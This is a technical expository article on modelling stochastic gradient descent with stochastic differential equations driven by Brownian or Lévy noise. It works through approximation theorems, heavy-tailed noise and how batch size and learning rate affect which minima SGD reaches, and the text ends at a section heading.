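# Modelling stochastic gradient descent as a diffusion or Lévy process, and what the models say about which minima it reaches

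## Stochastic gradient descent, its noise and the question of which minimum it reaches

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, and training means finding weights that make the function fit a set of examples. A loss function measures how poorly the function fits them. SGD lowers the loss in many small steps, computing each step from a small random sample of the examples instead of all of them, so every step is noisy.

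Large networks can usually fit their training examples in many different ways, and some of these fits perform much better than others on new data. Which one SGD reaches depends partly on its settings. To explain this, researchers often model SGD with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), a differential equation with a random driving term. The random term can be Brownian motion, which moves continuously, or a Lévy process with jumps. The two kinds of equation give different predictions about which minima SGD leaves and how quickly.

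### The update and its noise

Let w be the vector of p weights, n the number of training examples and ℓᵢ(w) the loss on example i. The training loss L(w) is the average of the n individual losses, and its gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction of steepest increase. Ordinary gradient descent steps against this full gradient. At step k, SGD instead draws a batch of b examples at random, averages their gradients into a batch gradient gₖ, and updates

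wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η gₖ,

where η is the learning rate. Adding and subtracting the full gradient splits the step in two:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η ∇L(wₖ) − η ξₖ, with ξₖ = gₖ − ∇L(wₖ).

The term ξₖ is the gradient noise. It averages to zero over the possible batches and is the only difference between SGD and gradient descent. Its covariance Σ(w) is a p × p matrix. The diagonal entries are the variances of the noise in each weight, and the off-diagonal entries are the covariances between the noise in different weights.

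Larger batches give less noise, and for independent draws the rate is easy to derive. Let S(w) be the covariance of the gradient of one randomly drawn example:

S(w) = (1/n) ∑ᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(w) ∇ℓᵢ(w)ᵀ − ∇L(w) ∇L(w)ᵀ.

The batch gradient is 1/b times a sum of b such draws. Covariances of independent draws add, so the sum has covariance b S(w), and the factor 1/b enters squared. Hence

Σ(w) = S(w)/b.

Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*, derive the same formula by counting how often each example enters a batch. They also derive it for sampling without replacement, where no example can appear twice in a batch. The factor 1/b then becomes (n − b)/(b(n − 1)), which is close to 1/b for small batches and is zero when the batch is the whole training set.

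Suppose a network with one weight is trained on four examples, whose gradients at the current weight are 3, 1, −1 and −3. The full gradient is zero, so gradient descent stops. SGD with batch size b = 1 keeps moving, because its gradient noise has variance 5. At b = 2 the variance is 2.5 if the examples are sampled with replacement and 5/3 if they are sampled without it.

The noise covariance also varies with the parameters, and it can vanish. Ziyin and colleagues point out that if the individual losses cannot be negative and the training loss is exactly zero, the loss on every training example is at its minimum. Every individual gradient is then zero, and so is the noise. SGD can therefore stop at a perfect fit, but it keeps moving around a minimum like the one in the earlier example, where the individual gradients are nonzero but cancel.

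### Many minima with the same training loss

A network is over-parameterised when it has more weights than training examples. Requiring the output to equal the target on each example imposes one equation on the weights, so n examples and p weights leave p − n directions free. Cooper (2018) proved in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* that, for smooth networks with one output and squared loss, the set of weights with zero loss, if not empty, is a smooth surface of dimension p − n, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, the surface has 950,000 dimensions.

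The simplest instance has two weights, u and v, and one training example. The network outputs uv, the target is 1, and the loss is ½(uv − 1)², which is zero along the whole curve uv = 1.

All points on that curve give the same output. In a real network, two points on the zero-loss surface agree on the training examples but can disagree on any other input. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, 2019) shows this with ResNet18, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. From a random start, plain SGD reached 100% training accuracy and 84.8% test accuracy. When SGD started from weights that already fitted random labels on corrupted copies of the pictures, it again reached 100% accuracy on the correct training labels, but only 56.0% on the test set.

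In the bad run, SGD travelled only about 0.2 in relative distance, against 0.95 from the random start, and its noise at b = 128 did not carry it out of the poor region. Combining random alterations of the training images with a penalty on large weights did move it out, and brought test accuracy above 94% from either start. A theory of the noise can therefore explain only part of which minimum SGD reaches, because the starting point and explicit regularisation also matter.

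### Flat minima and wide basins

The usual way to tell minima of equal loss apart is by their curvature. With one weight, curvature is the second derivative of the loss. With many weights its place goes to the Hessian H, the matrix of all second derivatives. Near a minimum m, a small displacement x raises the loss to about

L(m + x) ≈ L(m) + ½ xᵀHx.

The eigenvalues of the Hessian H are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. Sharpness here means the largest eigenvalue, and a flat minimum is one with low curvature. On the zero-loss surface that Cooper describes, H has n positive eigenvalues and p − n zero eigenvalues, and the zero eigenvalues correspond to directions along the surface.

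In the two-weight example, the eigenvalues at a minimum are 0 and u² + v². Sharpness is therefore 2 at the point (1, 1) and about 100 at the point (10, 0.1), although both lie on the same connected curve of minima and give the same output. SGD could move along this curve from a sharp minimum to a flat one without increasing the loss. Sharpness also depends partly on how the weights are scaled. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) note in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that multiplying one layer of a network by a constant and dividing the next by it leaves the function unchanged, which is a problem for most measures of flatness.

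The flatness of a minimum differs from the width of its basin. If we plot the loss against a single weight, the basin is the stretch between the hilltops on either side of the minimum, and its width here means the distance from the minimum to the edge. A minimum can be sharp but have a wide basin, like a thin groove at the bottom of a broad bowl, or flat but have a narrow basin, like a trench with a level floor and steep walls close together.

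The height of the loss barrier around a minimum is a third property, separate from width and curvature. Take a valley shaped like a cosine wave, with distance a from the bottom to the hilltop and a barrier of height h. The curvature at the bottom is π²h/(2a²). Doubling the width and quadrupling the height leaves this unchanged, so measuring the curvature there cannot distinguish the two valleys. This matters for theories of escape because, with Brownian noise, the time SGD takes to leave a basin depends mainly on the barrier height and less on the curvature, while with heavy-tailed Lévy noise it depends mainly on the width.

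With many weights, a basin's width depends on the direction in which it is measured. Fan and colleagues estimate a basin's size by moving away from the minimum along 500 random directions and recording the distance along each at which the training loss passes a threshold.

### Brownian motion, stable distributions and Lévy processes

Brownian motion is random movement like the jitter of pollen grains in water. Its path is continuous, its movements in separate time intervals are independent, and its displacement over a time t has a Gaussian distribution with variance t. Because the path is continuous, a process that moves this way has to pass through every point on the slope to get out of a valley, however strong the noise.

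The argument for Gaussian noise in SGD is that a batch gradient is an average of many independent draws, and by the central limit theorem such an average is approximately Gaussian if the draws have finite variance. If the variance is infinite, the limit can be a non-Gaussian stable distribution. A distribution is stable if a sum of independent draws from it has the same shape as a single draw, apart from shift and scale.

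If a lamp some distance from an infinitely long, straight wall points towards the wall at a uniformly random angle, the position of its spot of light follows the Cauchy distribution, which is stable. The spot usually lands near the lamp, but occasionally the beam is almost parallel to the wall and the spot lands very far away. The average position of a thousand such spots is exactly as spread out as the position of one.

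The tail index α, a number between 0 and 2, says how common such extremes are. Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, work with the symmetric stable distributions, which have the characteristic function

E[exp(iωX)] = exp(−|σω|^α),

where σ sets the scale. At α = 2 this is a Gaussian. Below 2 the variance is infinite, and the chance of a value beyond x falls off only like x^(−α). The lamp has α = 1. For a Gaussian, a value more than four standard deviations out is about 700 times rarer than one more than two out. For α = 1.5, doubling a threshold far out in the tail makes exceeding it only about 2.8 times rarer.

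Averaging also reduces the noise less when α is below 2. The formula implies that the mean of b draws has a scale proportional to b^(1/α − 1). For a Gaussian (α = 2) this is 1/√b, which agrees with a covariance of S/b, and at α = 1 averaging does not reduce the scale at all. On a finite training set, though, the noise at fixed weights takes only finitely many values, so its variance is finite and falls exactly as 1/b. A stable distribution with α below 2 can therefore at most approximate the noise over some range of sizes.

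A Lévy process is a random process whose changes over separate intervals are independent, with the distribution of each change depending only on the interval's length. It can be pictured as an insurer's cash balance, which rises steadily with premiums and drops at once when a claim comes in. Brownian motion is the case without jumps. Şimşekli and colleagues propose modelling SGD with stable Lévy motion, in which the change over a time t follows a stable distribution with scale t^(1/α). When α is below 2, the path jumps. Most jumps are tiny, but occasionally one is very large and can land in the next valley without touching the slope in between.

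### Large batches and sharp minima

The debate over how SGD selects a minimum grew from an observation about batch size. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained each of six networks at two batch sizes, b = 256 and 10% of the training data. They used Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step for each weight, repeated every run from five random starts, and trained until the loss stopped improving. Training accuracy ended above 98% in every case, but test accuracy was lower with the larger batches for all six networks.

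Calculating Hessian eigenvalues required too much computation, so they instead searched a small box around each solution for the highest loss. They measured sharpness as the rise from the solution's loss to this maximum, expressed as a percentage of one plus the solution's loss.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, b = 256 | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, b = 256 | Sharpness, large batch |
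|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (digits) | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

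Keskar and colleagues proposed that gradient noise pushes small-batch training out of the basins of sharp minima, and that large batches have too little noise to do so. On CIFAR-10, going from b = 256 to b = 5,000 cuts Σ by a factor of about 20. In a further experiment that fits their account, they saved a small-batch run after each of 100 passes through the data and continued from every saved point with large batches. The large-batch runs that started from early points ended at sharp minima and tested badly, while those that started from late enough points ended at flatter minima and tested well, so large-batch training could evidently stay at a flat minimum once it was near one.

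None of this isolates the effect of the noise, because batch size also changes how many updates a network gets. A pass through CIFAR-10 takes 196 steps at b = 256 and 10 at b = 5,000. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) cites experiments that closed the accuracy gap by adjusting the number of updates. It also cites others that trained on the large image collection ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 and no loss of accuracy, after raising the learning rate in proportion to b and building up to it gradually at the start of training. Keskar and colleagues themselves found that randomly altering the training images closed much of the accuracy gap, while the large-batch minima stayed sharp.

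The basic pattern has held up in newer experiments. In *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, Balsubramani (2026) trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and found that the largest Hessian eigenvalue was 94 at b = 32 and 613 at b = 8,192. The gap between test and training loss was 0.23 at the smaller batch size and 0.40 at the larger. Across optimisers, however, the flattest solutions had the widest gap. It therefore helps to split the hypothesis into two claims, as *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Large Batch Training in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) does: that large batches lead to sharp minima, and that sharp minima cause worse test results. Modelling SGD as a random process bears directly on the first claim, but the second needs separate evidence.

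There are four competing views of how SGD selects a minimum. In the Gaussian view, noise resembling Brownian motion drives SGD over the barriers around sharp minima. In the Lévy view, rare large jumps carry it out of narrow basins, however deep they are. In the drift view, noise moves SGD slowly along a connected set of minima towards flatter parts, without crossing any barriers. In the finite-step view, the learning rate limits the sharpness of the minimum, because steps of a given size overshoot in a valley that curves too strongly. The views differ on how heavy the tails of the noise are, whether a continuous-time equation still approximates SGD well at practical learning rates, and how the choice of minimum relates to generalisation, the performance on data not used in training.

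## How a small step size turns SGD into a stochastic differential equation

The Gaussian and Lévy views both start by replacing the discrete steps of SGD with a process in continuous time. SGD belongs to stochastic approximation, the search for a root or a minimum with noisy measurements, and *A Rate Transfer Method* (2026) credits Ljung with introducing differential equations to that field in 1977. Ljung's equation had no random term. In 2015, two groups used heuristic arguments to propose stochastic differential equations for SGD, and a theorem about how closely such an equation follows SGD came in 2017.

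### From discrete steps to Brownian motion

Gradient descent moves the weights by −η∇L(w) at every step. Let each step take η units of time, so that step k happens at time t = ηk. The weights then move with velocity −∇L(w), and as η shrinks the steps merge into the gradient flow

dX/dt = −∇L(X),

where X is the continuous-time counterpart of the weights w. Gradient descent is Euler's method for solving this equation: move in a straight line for a time η, then compute a new direction.

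For SGD the equation needs a random term. Let W be a p-dimensional Brownian motion, whose change over a time η is Gaussian with covariance η times the identity matrix. If the equation contains a term A dW, for some matrix A, one Euler step adds noise with covariance ηAAᵀ. An SGD step adds the noise −ηξ, which has covariance η²Σ. The two agree when AAᵀ = ηΣ, and this gives

dX = −∇L(X) dt + (ηΣ(X))^(1/2) dW,

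where the power ½ stands for the symmetric square root of the matrix.

A factor η remains in front of Σ because SGD takes t/η steps in a time t, each adding independent noise of covariance η²Σ. If Σ is constant, the total noise covariance is ηtΣ. A smaller learning rate therefore means less noise over the same time, even though SGD takes more steps. Since Σ = S/b, the noise term depends on the learning rate and the batch size only through their ratio η/b.

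Li, Tai and E (2017), in *Stochastic modified equations and adaptive stochastic gradient algorithms*, work through a case with an exact solution. It has one weight x and two training examples, with losses (x − 1)² − 1 and (x + 1)² − 1. The training loss is their average, L = x². With b = 1, the batch gradient is 2x plus or minus 2, so the noise variance is 4 everywhere and the equation becomes

dX = −2X dt + 2√η dW.

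This is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which combines a pull proportional to the displacement with Brownian noise. Starting from x₀, it has mean x₀e^(−2t) and variance η(1 − e^(−4t)). The process first descends towards the minimum and then fluctuates around it with a standard deviation of about √η. For x₀ = 1 and η = 0.005, the mean falls below the standard deviation after about 265 steps. Li, Tai and E ran SGD 5,000 times with these settings, and the mean and spread of the runs agreed well with a slightly corrected form of the equation.

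### The approximation theorem

The randomness in SGD comes from the choice of examples, and the randomness in the equation comes from a separate Brownian motion. A single run of one therefore has no matching run of the other, and only averages over many runs are comparable. Take a test function g of the weights, such as one weight, its square or the loss, and fix a time horizon T. The process X is a weak approximation of order r if for every such g there is a constant C, independent of η, with

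|E g(wₖ) − E g(X at time ηk)| ≤ C η^r for every step k up to T/η.

Here E denotes the average over runs. Each test function and its first r + 1 derivatives must be continuous and grow no faster than a polynomial. Every polynomial qualifies, so the bound covers the means, variances and all higher moments of the weights. A strong approximation is more demanding because it requires the two processes to stay close on each run.

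Li, Tai and E stated two results in 2017, and proved them in greater generality in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018). The equation derived above is a weak approximation of order 1. The following one is of order 2:

dX = −∇( L(X) + (η/4)|∇L(X)|² ) dt + (ηΣ(X))^(1/2) dW.

They call both "stochastic modified equations", after a technique in numerical analysis that describes a finite-step scheme by a differential equation with small correction terms.

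In the two-example case, the correction changes the drift from −2X to −2(1 + η)X. Each SGD step multiplies the mean by 1 − 2η, so the exact mean is easy to compare with both equations. From x₀ = 1, the means at time t = 1 are:

| Learning rate | Steps | SGD | Order-1 equation | Order-2 equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.1074 | 0.1353 | 0.1108 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.1216 | 0.1353 | 0.1225 |

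Halving the learning rate halves the first equation's error, from 0.028 to 0.014, and reduces the second equation's error to about a quarter, from 0.0034 to 0.0009.

The theorem requires the loss to be smooth. For order 2, the loss needs two continuous derivatives and weak derivatives up to the fourth that grow no faster than a polynomial. For order 1, one continuous derivative and weak derivatives up to the third are enough. The gradient of each individual loss must also be Lipschitz, which means that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance the parameters move. Finally, SGD must draw its batches independently from the same distribution.

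Li and colleagues consider the Lipschitz condition the most restrictive. Even the smallest network in the previous section, with loss ½(uv − 1)², violates it, because the gradient of the loss grows like the cube of the distance from the origin along the line u = v. They point out that if the iterates stay in a bounded region, changing the loss outside that region can restore the condition without affecting SGD.

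Most training programs do not draw examples independently. They usually shuffle the data and go through all of it before using any example again. In the earlier case of four examples with gradients 3, 1, −1 and −3, one shuffled pass with b = 1 moves the weight by zero in total, whatever the order, as long as the gradients barely change during the pass. Four independent draws instead give a displacement with variance 20η². Perko (2025), in *Towards Continuous-Time Approximations for Stochastic Gradient Descent without Replacement*, observes that after the first pass, the next move of shuffled SGD depends on more than the current weights. Brownian motion has no such memory, so Perko proposes driving the equation with an "epoched Brownian motion", which in the simplest case repeats the same random path on every pass. The proposal is heuristic, but Perko proves that the new equation converges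 for strongly convex losses and decaying learning rates. In linear regression, its random limit has the same mean and covariance as the least-squares estimate.

### Matching the moments of one step

The proof compares a single SGD step with the movement of the SDE over a time η. Starting from w, the SGD displacement D = −ηg has the moments

E D = −η∇L, E DDᵀ = η²(∇L∇Lᵀ + Σ),

and products of three of its components are of size η³. The order-1 equation has the same second moments up to an error of size η³, and its third-order products are also of size η³. Its mean displacement is different:

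−η∇L + ½η²H∇L + terms of size η³.

The order-2 equation has an extra drift term because the continuous process keeps updating its direction as the gradient changes, while SGD follows the gradient from the starting point for the whole step. Since ∇|∇L|² = 2H∇L, adding −(η/4)∇|∇L|² to the drift cancels the difference.

A smooth test function g is close to its Taylor polynomial over the short distance covered in one step, so when the moments of the SGD and SDE steps agree to within η³, so do the averages of g after one step. To extend this to a whole run, Li and colleagues start with a run made only of SDE steps and replace them one at a time with SGD steps. Each replacement changes the final average by at most a constant times η³. There are T/η replacements, so the total change is at most a constant times η².

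They smooth the coefficients slightly, prove the bound, and then let the smoothing go to zero, because the square root of Σ can fail to be smooth where Σ is singular, that is, where some direction has no noise. *Stochastic Modified Equations for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Infinite-Dimensional Hilbert Spaces* (2026) extends the second-order bound to infinitely many parameters, though it compares SGD with a discretised version of the equation.

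This argument uses only the mean and covariance of the gradient noise. In the two-example case, the noise takes only the values −2 and +2, but the approximating equation is still driven by Brownian motion. So if a Brownian equation approximates SGD well under these conditions, that is not evidence that individual batch gradients are Gaussian.

### The noise vanishes with the learning rate

For order 1, the one-step moments need to agree only to within η². The noise covariance η²Σ is already of that size, so replacing Σ does not affect the order. *A Comparison of Continuous-Time Approximations to Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ankirchner and Perko, 2024) makes this precise. Gradient flow, which has no noise, is also a weak approximation of order 1, and so is an SDE with almost any smooth noise coefficient. In the two-example case, gradient flow misses the entire variance of the weight, but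 this variance is at most about η, which the order-1 bound allows.

As the learning rate η goes to zero, the noise term (ηΣ)^(1/2) dW disappears, so the limit of SGD over a fixed time is gradient flow. Each learning rate has its own SDE.

A random limit appears only after magnifying the deviation from gradient flow by 1/√η. To leading order, Li and colleagues find that the weights have a Gaussian distribution around the gradient-flow path, with covariance ηV, where V starts at zero and satisfies

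dV/dt = Σ − VH − HV.

Noise increases the spread and positive curvature reduces it. With one weight, V near a minimum settles at Σ/(2H), which equals 1 in the two-example case. The whole distribution lies around a single path leading to a single minimum, so this limit describes local fluctuations but not how SGD reaches one minimum rather than another.

The equations' errors have the same order in η, so Ankirchner and Perko calculated the coefficient of η in each error. They compared three approximations for linear regression, using the population loss as the test function. The SDE whose noise depends on the current weights was the most accurate at small batch sizes, an SDE with constant noise was the most accurate at intermediate sizes, and gradient flow was the most accurate at large sizes. The batch size at which gradient flow becomes the most accurate increases with the share of the run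 that SGD spends fluctuating around the minimum. Including noise therefore improves the approximation most in small-batch training and late in a run.

A weak-order bound does not guarantee that the equation accurately predicts rare escapes from minima, which the Gaussian view relies on to explain which minimum SGD reaches. With Brownian noise, the probability of crossing a loss barrier within a fixed time shrinks exponentially in 1/η, faster than any power of η. Once η is small, an equation could therefore get this probability wrong by a factor of a thousand and still satisfy an order-2 bound.

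Other limits keep the noise by letting the number of weights grow as the step size shrinks. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) derives such a limit for a simplified network whose output is linear in its input. At large learning rates, this limit follows SGD more closely than the usual covariance-matched SDE does.

### Long training runs

The constant C depends on the horizon T, the number of weights and the Lipschitz constants, and Li and colleagues do not work out how. Bréhier, Dambrine and En-Nebbazi (2024), in *Error Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Optimization Schemes Using Modified Equations*, note that the standard method of proof can give a C that grows exponentially with T.

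For a fixed η, the gap between SGD and the order-1 equation can grow exponentially with time, even though it vanishes as η → 0 at any fixed time. On a hilltop with loss −½λx², each SGD step multiplies the mean displacement by 1 + ηλ, while the equation multiplies it by e^(λη) over the same interval. After a time t the two means differ by about ½ηλ²t e^(λt) times the initial displacement. Practical runs reach large values of t. A hundred passes through CIFAR-10 at b = 256 take 19,600 steps, which at η = 0.1 is a time of T = 1,960.

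There are two ways around the problem. *A Rate Transfer Method* restarts the SDE from the current SGD weights at regular intervals, so each comparison covers only a short time. Bréhier and colleagues assume that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is everywhere above some positive number. Any two paths then approach each other, and earlier errors shrink. For Gaussian noise, they prove error bounds that hold for all times at once, of order η for gradient flow and η² for the corrected SDE. The second bound also requires the corrected loss L + (η/4)|∇L|² to be strongly convex. But a strongly convex loss has only one minimum, so these results do not apply to losses with several minima that SGD might reach.

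To describe the long run itself, one has to take the limits in the opposite order, first letting the number of steps go to infinity at a fixed learning rate η and then letting η go to zero. Zhang, Mao and Mukherjee (2026) do this for convex losses in *Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima*. They describe the minimum by a flatness order m, meaning that the loss near it grows like the m-th power of the distance from it. An ordinary quadratic minimum has m = 2, and for larger m the curvature at the minimum is zero.

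They prove that SGD settles into a unique stationary distribution, and that its typical distance from the minimum is proportional to η^(1/m). A short calculation with one weight shows where the exponent comes from. Let the loss be |x|^m/m, so that the pull towards the minimum has size |x|^(m−1), and write x = η^(1/m) y. One SGD step then changes y by a pull of size η^(2−2/m)|y|^(m−1) and a noise term of variance η^(2−2/m)Σ. If each step counts as η^(2−2/m) units of time, both terms have the right size for an SDE, and η drops out:

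dY = −Y|Y|^(m−2) dt + Σ^(1/2) dW.

At η = 0.0001, the typical distance is about 0.01 for m = 2 and 0.1 for m = 4, up to constant factors.

The stationary density of Y is proportional to exp(−2|y|^m/(mΣ)), which is Gaussian for m = 2 and non-Gaussian for every m above 2. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this by estimating the median of data that are scarce near it, which makes the minimum flat. For m = 4, the rescaled error has a limiting density proportional to exp(−2z⁴), and their calculations for small η match it. This density has thinner tails than a Gaussian, so weights can be non-Gaussian without heavy-tailed noise or jumps.

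Flatness also slows SGD's approach to the stationary distribution. Zhang and colleagues prove that the influence of the starting point is multiplied by at most 1 − cη^(m−1) at each step, for some constant c. At η = 0.01, the number of steps that guarantees convergence is on the order of 100 for m = 2 and a million for m = 4.

Their theorem allows noise that is correlated from one step to the next, in which case Σ also includes the correlations between steps. It does not extend to the zero-loss surfaces of over-parameterised networks. The loss is constant along such a surface, so no finite m describes it. The noise also vanishes at a perfect fit, whereas the theorem requires noise at the minimum when m is above 2.

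### The Lévy equation

The derivation for stable noise follows the same steps with a different scaling. Şimşekli and colleagues assume that every component of the gradient noise follows a symmetric stable distribution with tail index α and scale σ. The noise in one SGD step then has scale ησ. Stable Lévy motion L^α changes over a time η by an amount with scale η^(1/α). To match the two, they split the factor η:

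ησ = η^(1/α) · η^((α−1)/α) σ.

The first factor is the change in the Lévy motion during one step, and what remains becomes the noise coefficient:

dX = −∇L(X) dt + η^((α−1)/α) σ dL^α.

The components of L^α in this equation are independent. At α = 2 the coefficient is √η σ, with the same factor √η as in the Brownian case. The convention for stable distributions makes the variance 2σ² there, so the equation agrees with the earlier one when Σ is 2σ² times the identity matrix.

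Since averaging over a batch multiplies σ by b^(1/α − 1), the coefficient is proportional to (η/b)^((α−1)/α), and again only the ratio of learning rate to batch size matters. But as η decreases, the noise shrinks more slowly than it does for α = 2. At η = 0.001, the factor η^((α−1)/α) is about 0.03 for α = 2 and 0.1 for α = 1.5. For α = 1 the factor is 1 at every learning rate, so the noise does not shrink.

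This derivation gives the form the equation must take if the noise is stable. Şimşekli and colleagues support that assumption with the generalised central limit theorem, which covers sums of draws with infinite variance. But their training loss is an average over n examples, so the noise at fixed weights has finite variance.

With a finite data set, no jumps can survive as η goes to zero. If the noise in the region SGD visits never exceeds some number M, it moves the weights by at most ηM in one step, while its accumulated effect over a fixed time is of size √η. Even the largest step therefore becomes negligible relative to the total fluctuation, and the fluctuations around gradient flow become Brownian. This means that for ordinary SGD on a fixed data set, the Lévy equation is a modelling assumption about finite learning rates that no limit theorem supports.

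It could still be a good model over limited stretches of training. Suppose the n individual gradients look like draws from a stable distribution. Over far fewer than n draws, SGD seldom uses the same example twice, so the accumulated noise looks much like a sum of independent draws from that distribution. Over a hundred passes, SGD uses every example about a hundred times, including the one with the largest gradient, and at fixed weights the sum is then close to Gaussian. A later section covers measurements of how heavy the tails are in real networks.

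### Proved Lévy limits

A limit with jumps does exist when the data have infinite variance and SGD draws a fresh example at every step. *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Infinite Variance* (Blanchet, Mijatović and Yang, 2024) studies this case for gradients with tail index α between 1 and 2. As η goes to zero, SGD still converges to gradient flow, and its deviations from the flow have size η^(1−1/α), up to a slowly varying factor such as a logarithm. After rescaling, the deviations converge to a process of Ornstein–Uhlenbeck type with jumps. The exponent is the same as in the equation of Şimşekli and colleagues, since 1 − 1/α = (α − 1)/α.

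In the examples of Blanchet and colleagues, the heavy tails come from the data. One example is linear regression with heavy-tailed errors in the targets, where the chance of an error beyond t is t^(−α). Another is logistic regression, a method for two-class problems, with heavy-tailed inputs. If the logistic model has a single weight and that weight has the correct sign, the model classifies very large inputs correctly and with great confidence, so they contribute almost no gradient and the heavy tails disappear. In their simulation of this case, the true weight was 1 and the starting value was −1. The weight jumped until it passed zero and then fluctuated only slightly. The tail of the noise can therefore change during training, which an equation with a fixed α cannot reproduce.

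Głowacki, Kulik and Soulier (2026), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent with mini-batching and infinite variance*, extend this work to batches that grow during training. For a loss with a single minimum, the distance from the minimum then scales as (η/b)^(1−1/α), again up to a slowly varying factor. They note that such theory covers only a single pass over the data, and that for repeated passes over a finite data set it is "rather unclear what heavy tails could refer to". A later section discusses a separate mechanism by which the weights can acquire heavy tails from light-tailed data when the learning rate stays constant.

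A Lévy limit can also arise without random sampling of data. In *Chaotic Regularization and Heavy-Tailed Limits for Deterministic Gradient Descent*, Lim, Wan and Şimşekli (2022) compute the full gradient at every step and add a perturbation from a chaotic system. This system repeatedly applies the Thaler map, a function from [0, 1] to itself. The map hardly moves points near zero, so the sequence occasionally stays there for a long time. While it does, the perturbation pushes the weights in the same direction at every step, and these small pushes add up to one large jump.

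Lim and colleagues prove that, for α between 1 and 2 and under regularity conditions, the perturbed algorithm converges to an SDE driven by a stable Lévy process as η goes to zero. The jumps remain in the limit because the algorithm multiplies the perturbation by η^(1/α), whereas SGD multiplies its gradient noise by η. At η = 0.001 and α = 1.5 these factors are 0.01 and 0.001, and the ratio between them grows as η shrinks. Similarly, adding Gaussian noise of size √η to each step of gradient descent gives an SDE whose Brownian noise does not vanish in the limit.

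## The Gaussian view: noise drives SGD out of sharp minima

The Gaussian view models SGD's noise as Brownian motion, which eventually carries SGD out of sharp minima and over the surrounding loss barriers. How strongly this favours flat minima depends on the noise covariance Σ. The preference is weak if the noise is equally strong in all directions and everywhere in weight space, and much stronger if the noise is largest in the directions of highest curvature, as it often is near a minimum.

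### Constant noise and the Gibbs density

Suppose first that Σ = σ²I, so the noise in every weight has the same variance σ² everywhere, and the noise in different weights is uncorrelated. The equation from the previous section becomes

dX = −∇L(X) dt + √η σ dW.

Many independent runs of this equation form a cloud of points in the space of weights. The Fokker–Planck equation describes how the density ρ of the cloud changes with time:

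∂ρ/∂t = ∇·( ρ∇L + (ησ²/2)∇ρ ).

The first term in the brackets moves the cloud downhill, and the second spreads it from crowded regions into emptier ones. The density stops changing if the two terms cancel everywhere. Dividing by ρ then gives ∇ log ρ = −2∇L/(ησ²), so the stationary density is

ρ(w) ∝ exp(−2L(w)/(ησ²)).

Physicists call this the Gibbs density, and ησ² acts as a temperature. The density exists if the loss grows fast enough far from the origin for the total probability to be finite. In the earlier two-example case, with L = x² and σ² = 4, it is a Gaussian with variance η, which agrees with the exact solution.

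The share of time that the process spends in each basin follows from integrating this density over the basin, with the loss replaced by its quadratic approximation at the minimum. For two minima A and B, the ratio of the shares is

P_A/P_B = √(det H_B/det H_A) · exp(2(L_B − L_A)/(ησ²)).

The square root favours the flatter minimum and the exponential favours the deeper one. Because σ² is inversely proportional to b, the temperature is proportional to η/b. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, derive a ratio of this form and conclude that η/b sets the trade between depth and flatness. (The exponent they print is a quarter of the one that follows from their own equation, but this does not affect the conclusion.)

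Suppose a model has one weight, the loss has curvature 100 at minimum A and 1 at minimum B, and A is deeper by 0.01. The flatness of B favours B by a factor of 10. At ησ² = 0.002, the depth of A favours A by a factor of e¹⁰, so the process spends about 2,200 times as long in A as in B. Raising η/b tenfold reduces the depth factor to e, and the process then spends about 3.7 times as long in B as in A.

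If the two minima have the same loss, however, the exponential equals 1 and η/b drops out of the ratio. In this model, a larger η/b makes a flat minimum more likely only relative to a deeper one, so it does not explain why SGD would reach one perfect fit rather than another. On the zero-loss surface of an over-parameterised network, the determinants are also zero, so the ratio is undefined. Jastrzębski and colleagues consider their assumptions too restrictive for practical training, since the noise must be isotropic and the process takes exponentially long to reach equilibrium.

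Their experiments support the role of the ratio η/b better than this model does. When they trained VGG11, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, the learning curve was nearly the same for η = 0.001 and b = 128 as for η = 0.005 and b = 640. They also trained four-layer networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 25 to 1,000. Among the runs that reached about 100% training accuracy, those with a higher η/b ended at flatter minima and did better on validation data. Runs with equal η/b stopped matching once both η and b were large, especially with a small training set.

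In another experiment on CIFAR-10, they varied the noise periodically during training. The largest Hessian eigenvalue ended at 11.0 when they varied η in discrete steps and at 9.0 when they varied b in the same way, compared with 19.5 when they kept both constant. Test accuracy was about 90.2% with either schedule and 88.2% with constant η and b. Changing b worked as well as changing η, which suggests that the noise matters and not only the step size, although they tuned the learning rate separately for each schedule. None of these experiments shows whether SGD crossed a barrier on its way to the flatter minimum.

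### Fluctuations around a single minimum

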